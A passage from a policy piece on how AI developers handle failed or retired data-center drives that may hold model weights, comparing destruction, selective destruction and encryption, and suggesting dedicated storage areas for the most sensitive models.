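A drive that never held any part of a model may still contain other secrets, such as training code or records of experiments, and a rule that covers only weights would not cover it. RAND (2026) has extended its framework beyond weights.

| Policy | What staff need to know | Main cost | Result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
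| Destroy every drive in the cluster | Which drives belong to it | Lost resale value | A drive missing from the list leaves readable |
| Destroy only drives that held weights | Where every copy has been | Tracking | A drive with an unrecorded copy leaves readable |
| Encrypt every drive from first use | Where every copy of every key is | Key management and some processing | A surviving key exposes the drives it protects |

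Encrypting drives from first use costs the least, and it protects a drive from the moment it fails. But theft of the key file could expose every drive already sold, and the developer could no longer destroy those drives. The policy also can't cover old drives that spent their first year unencrypted, so the developer has to destroy them.

A developer can reduce the cost of following the laboratories' rule by applying it to a smaller area. RAND's level 3 already requires that devices storing weights be used for nothing else, and even Google rents out some servers that only one customer uses. If the most sensitive models are trained and run on dedicated machines with their own storage, the developer can treat every drive in that area as having held weights. The other drives in the data center can follow the provider's normal procedure, as long as staff regularly check that no weights have left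 the area.

Encryption and destruction work best together, because destroying a drive protects its data even if somebody kept a copy of the encryption key. A developer that wanted to start small could begin with inference servers, which often hold complete models, and failed flash drives, which normally go back to the vendor.
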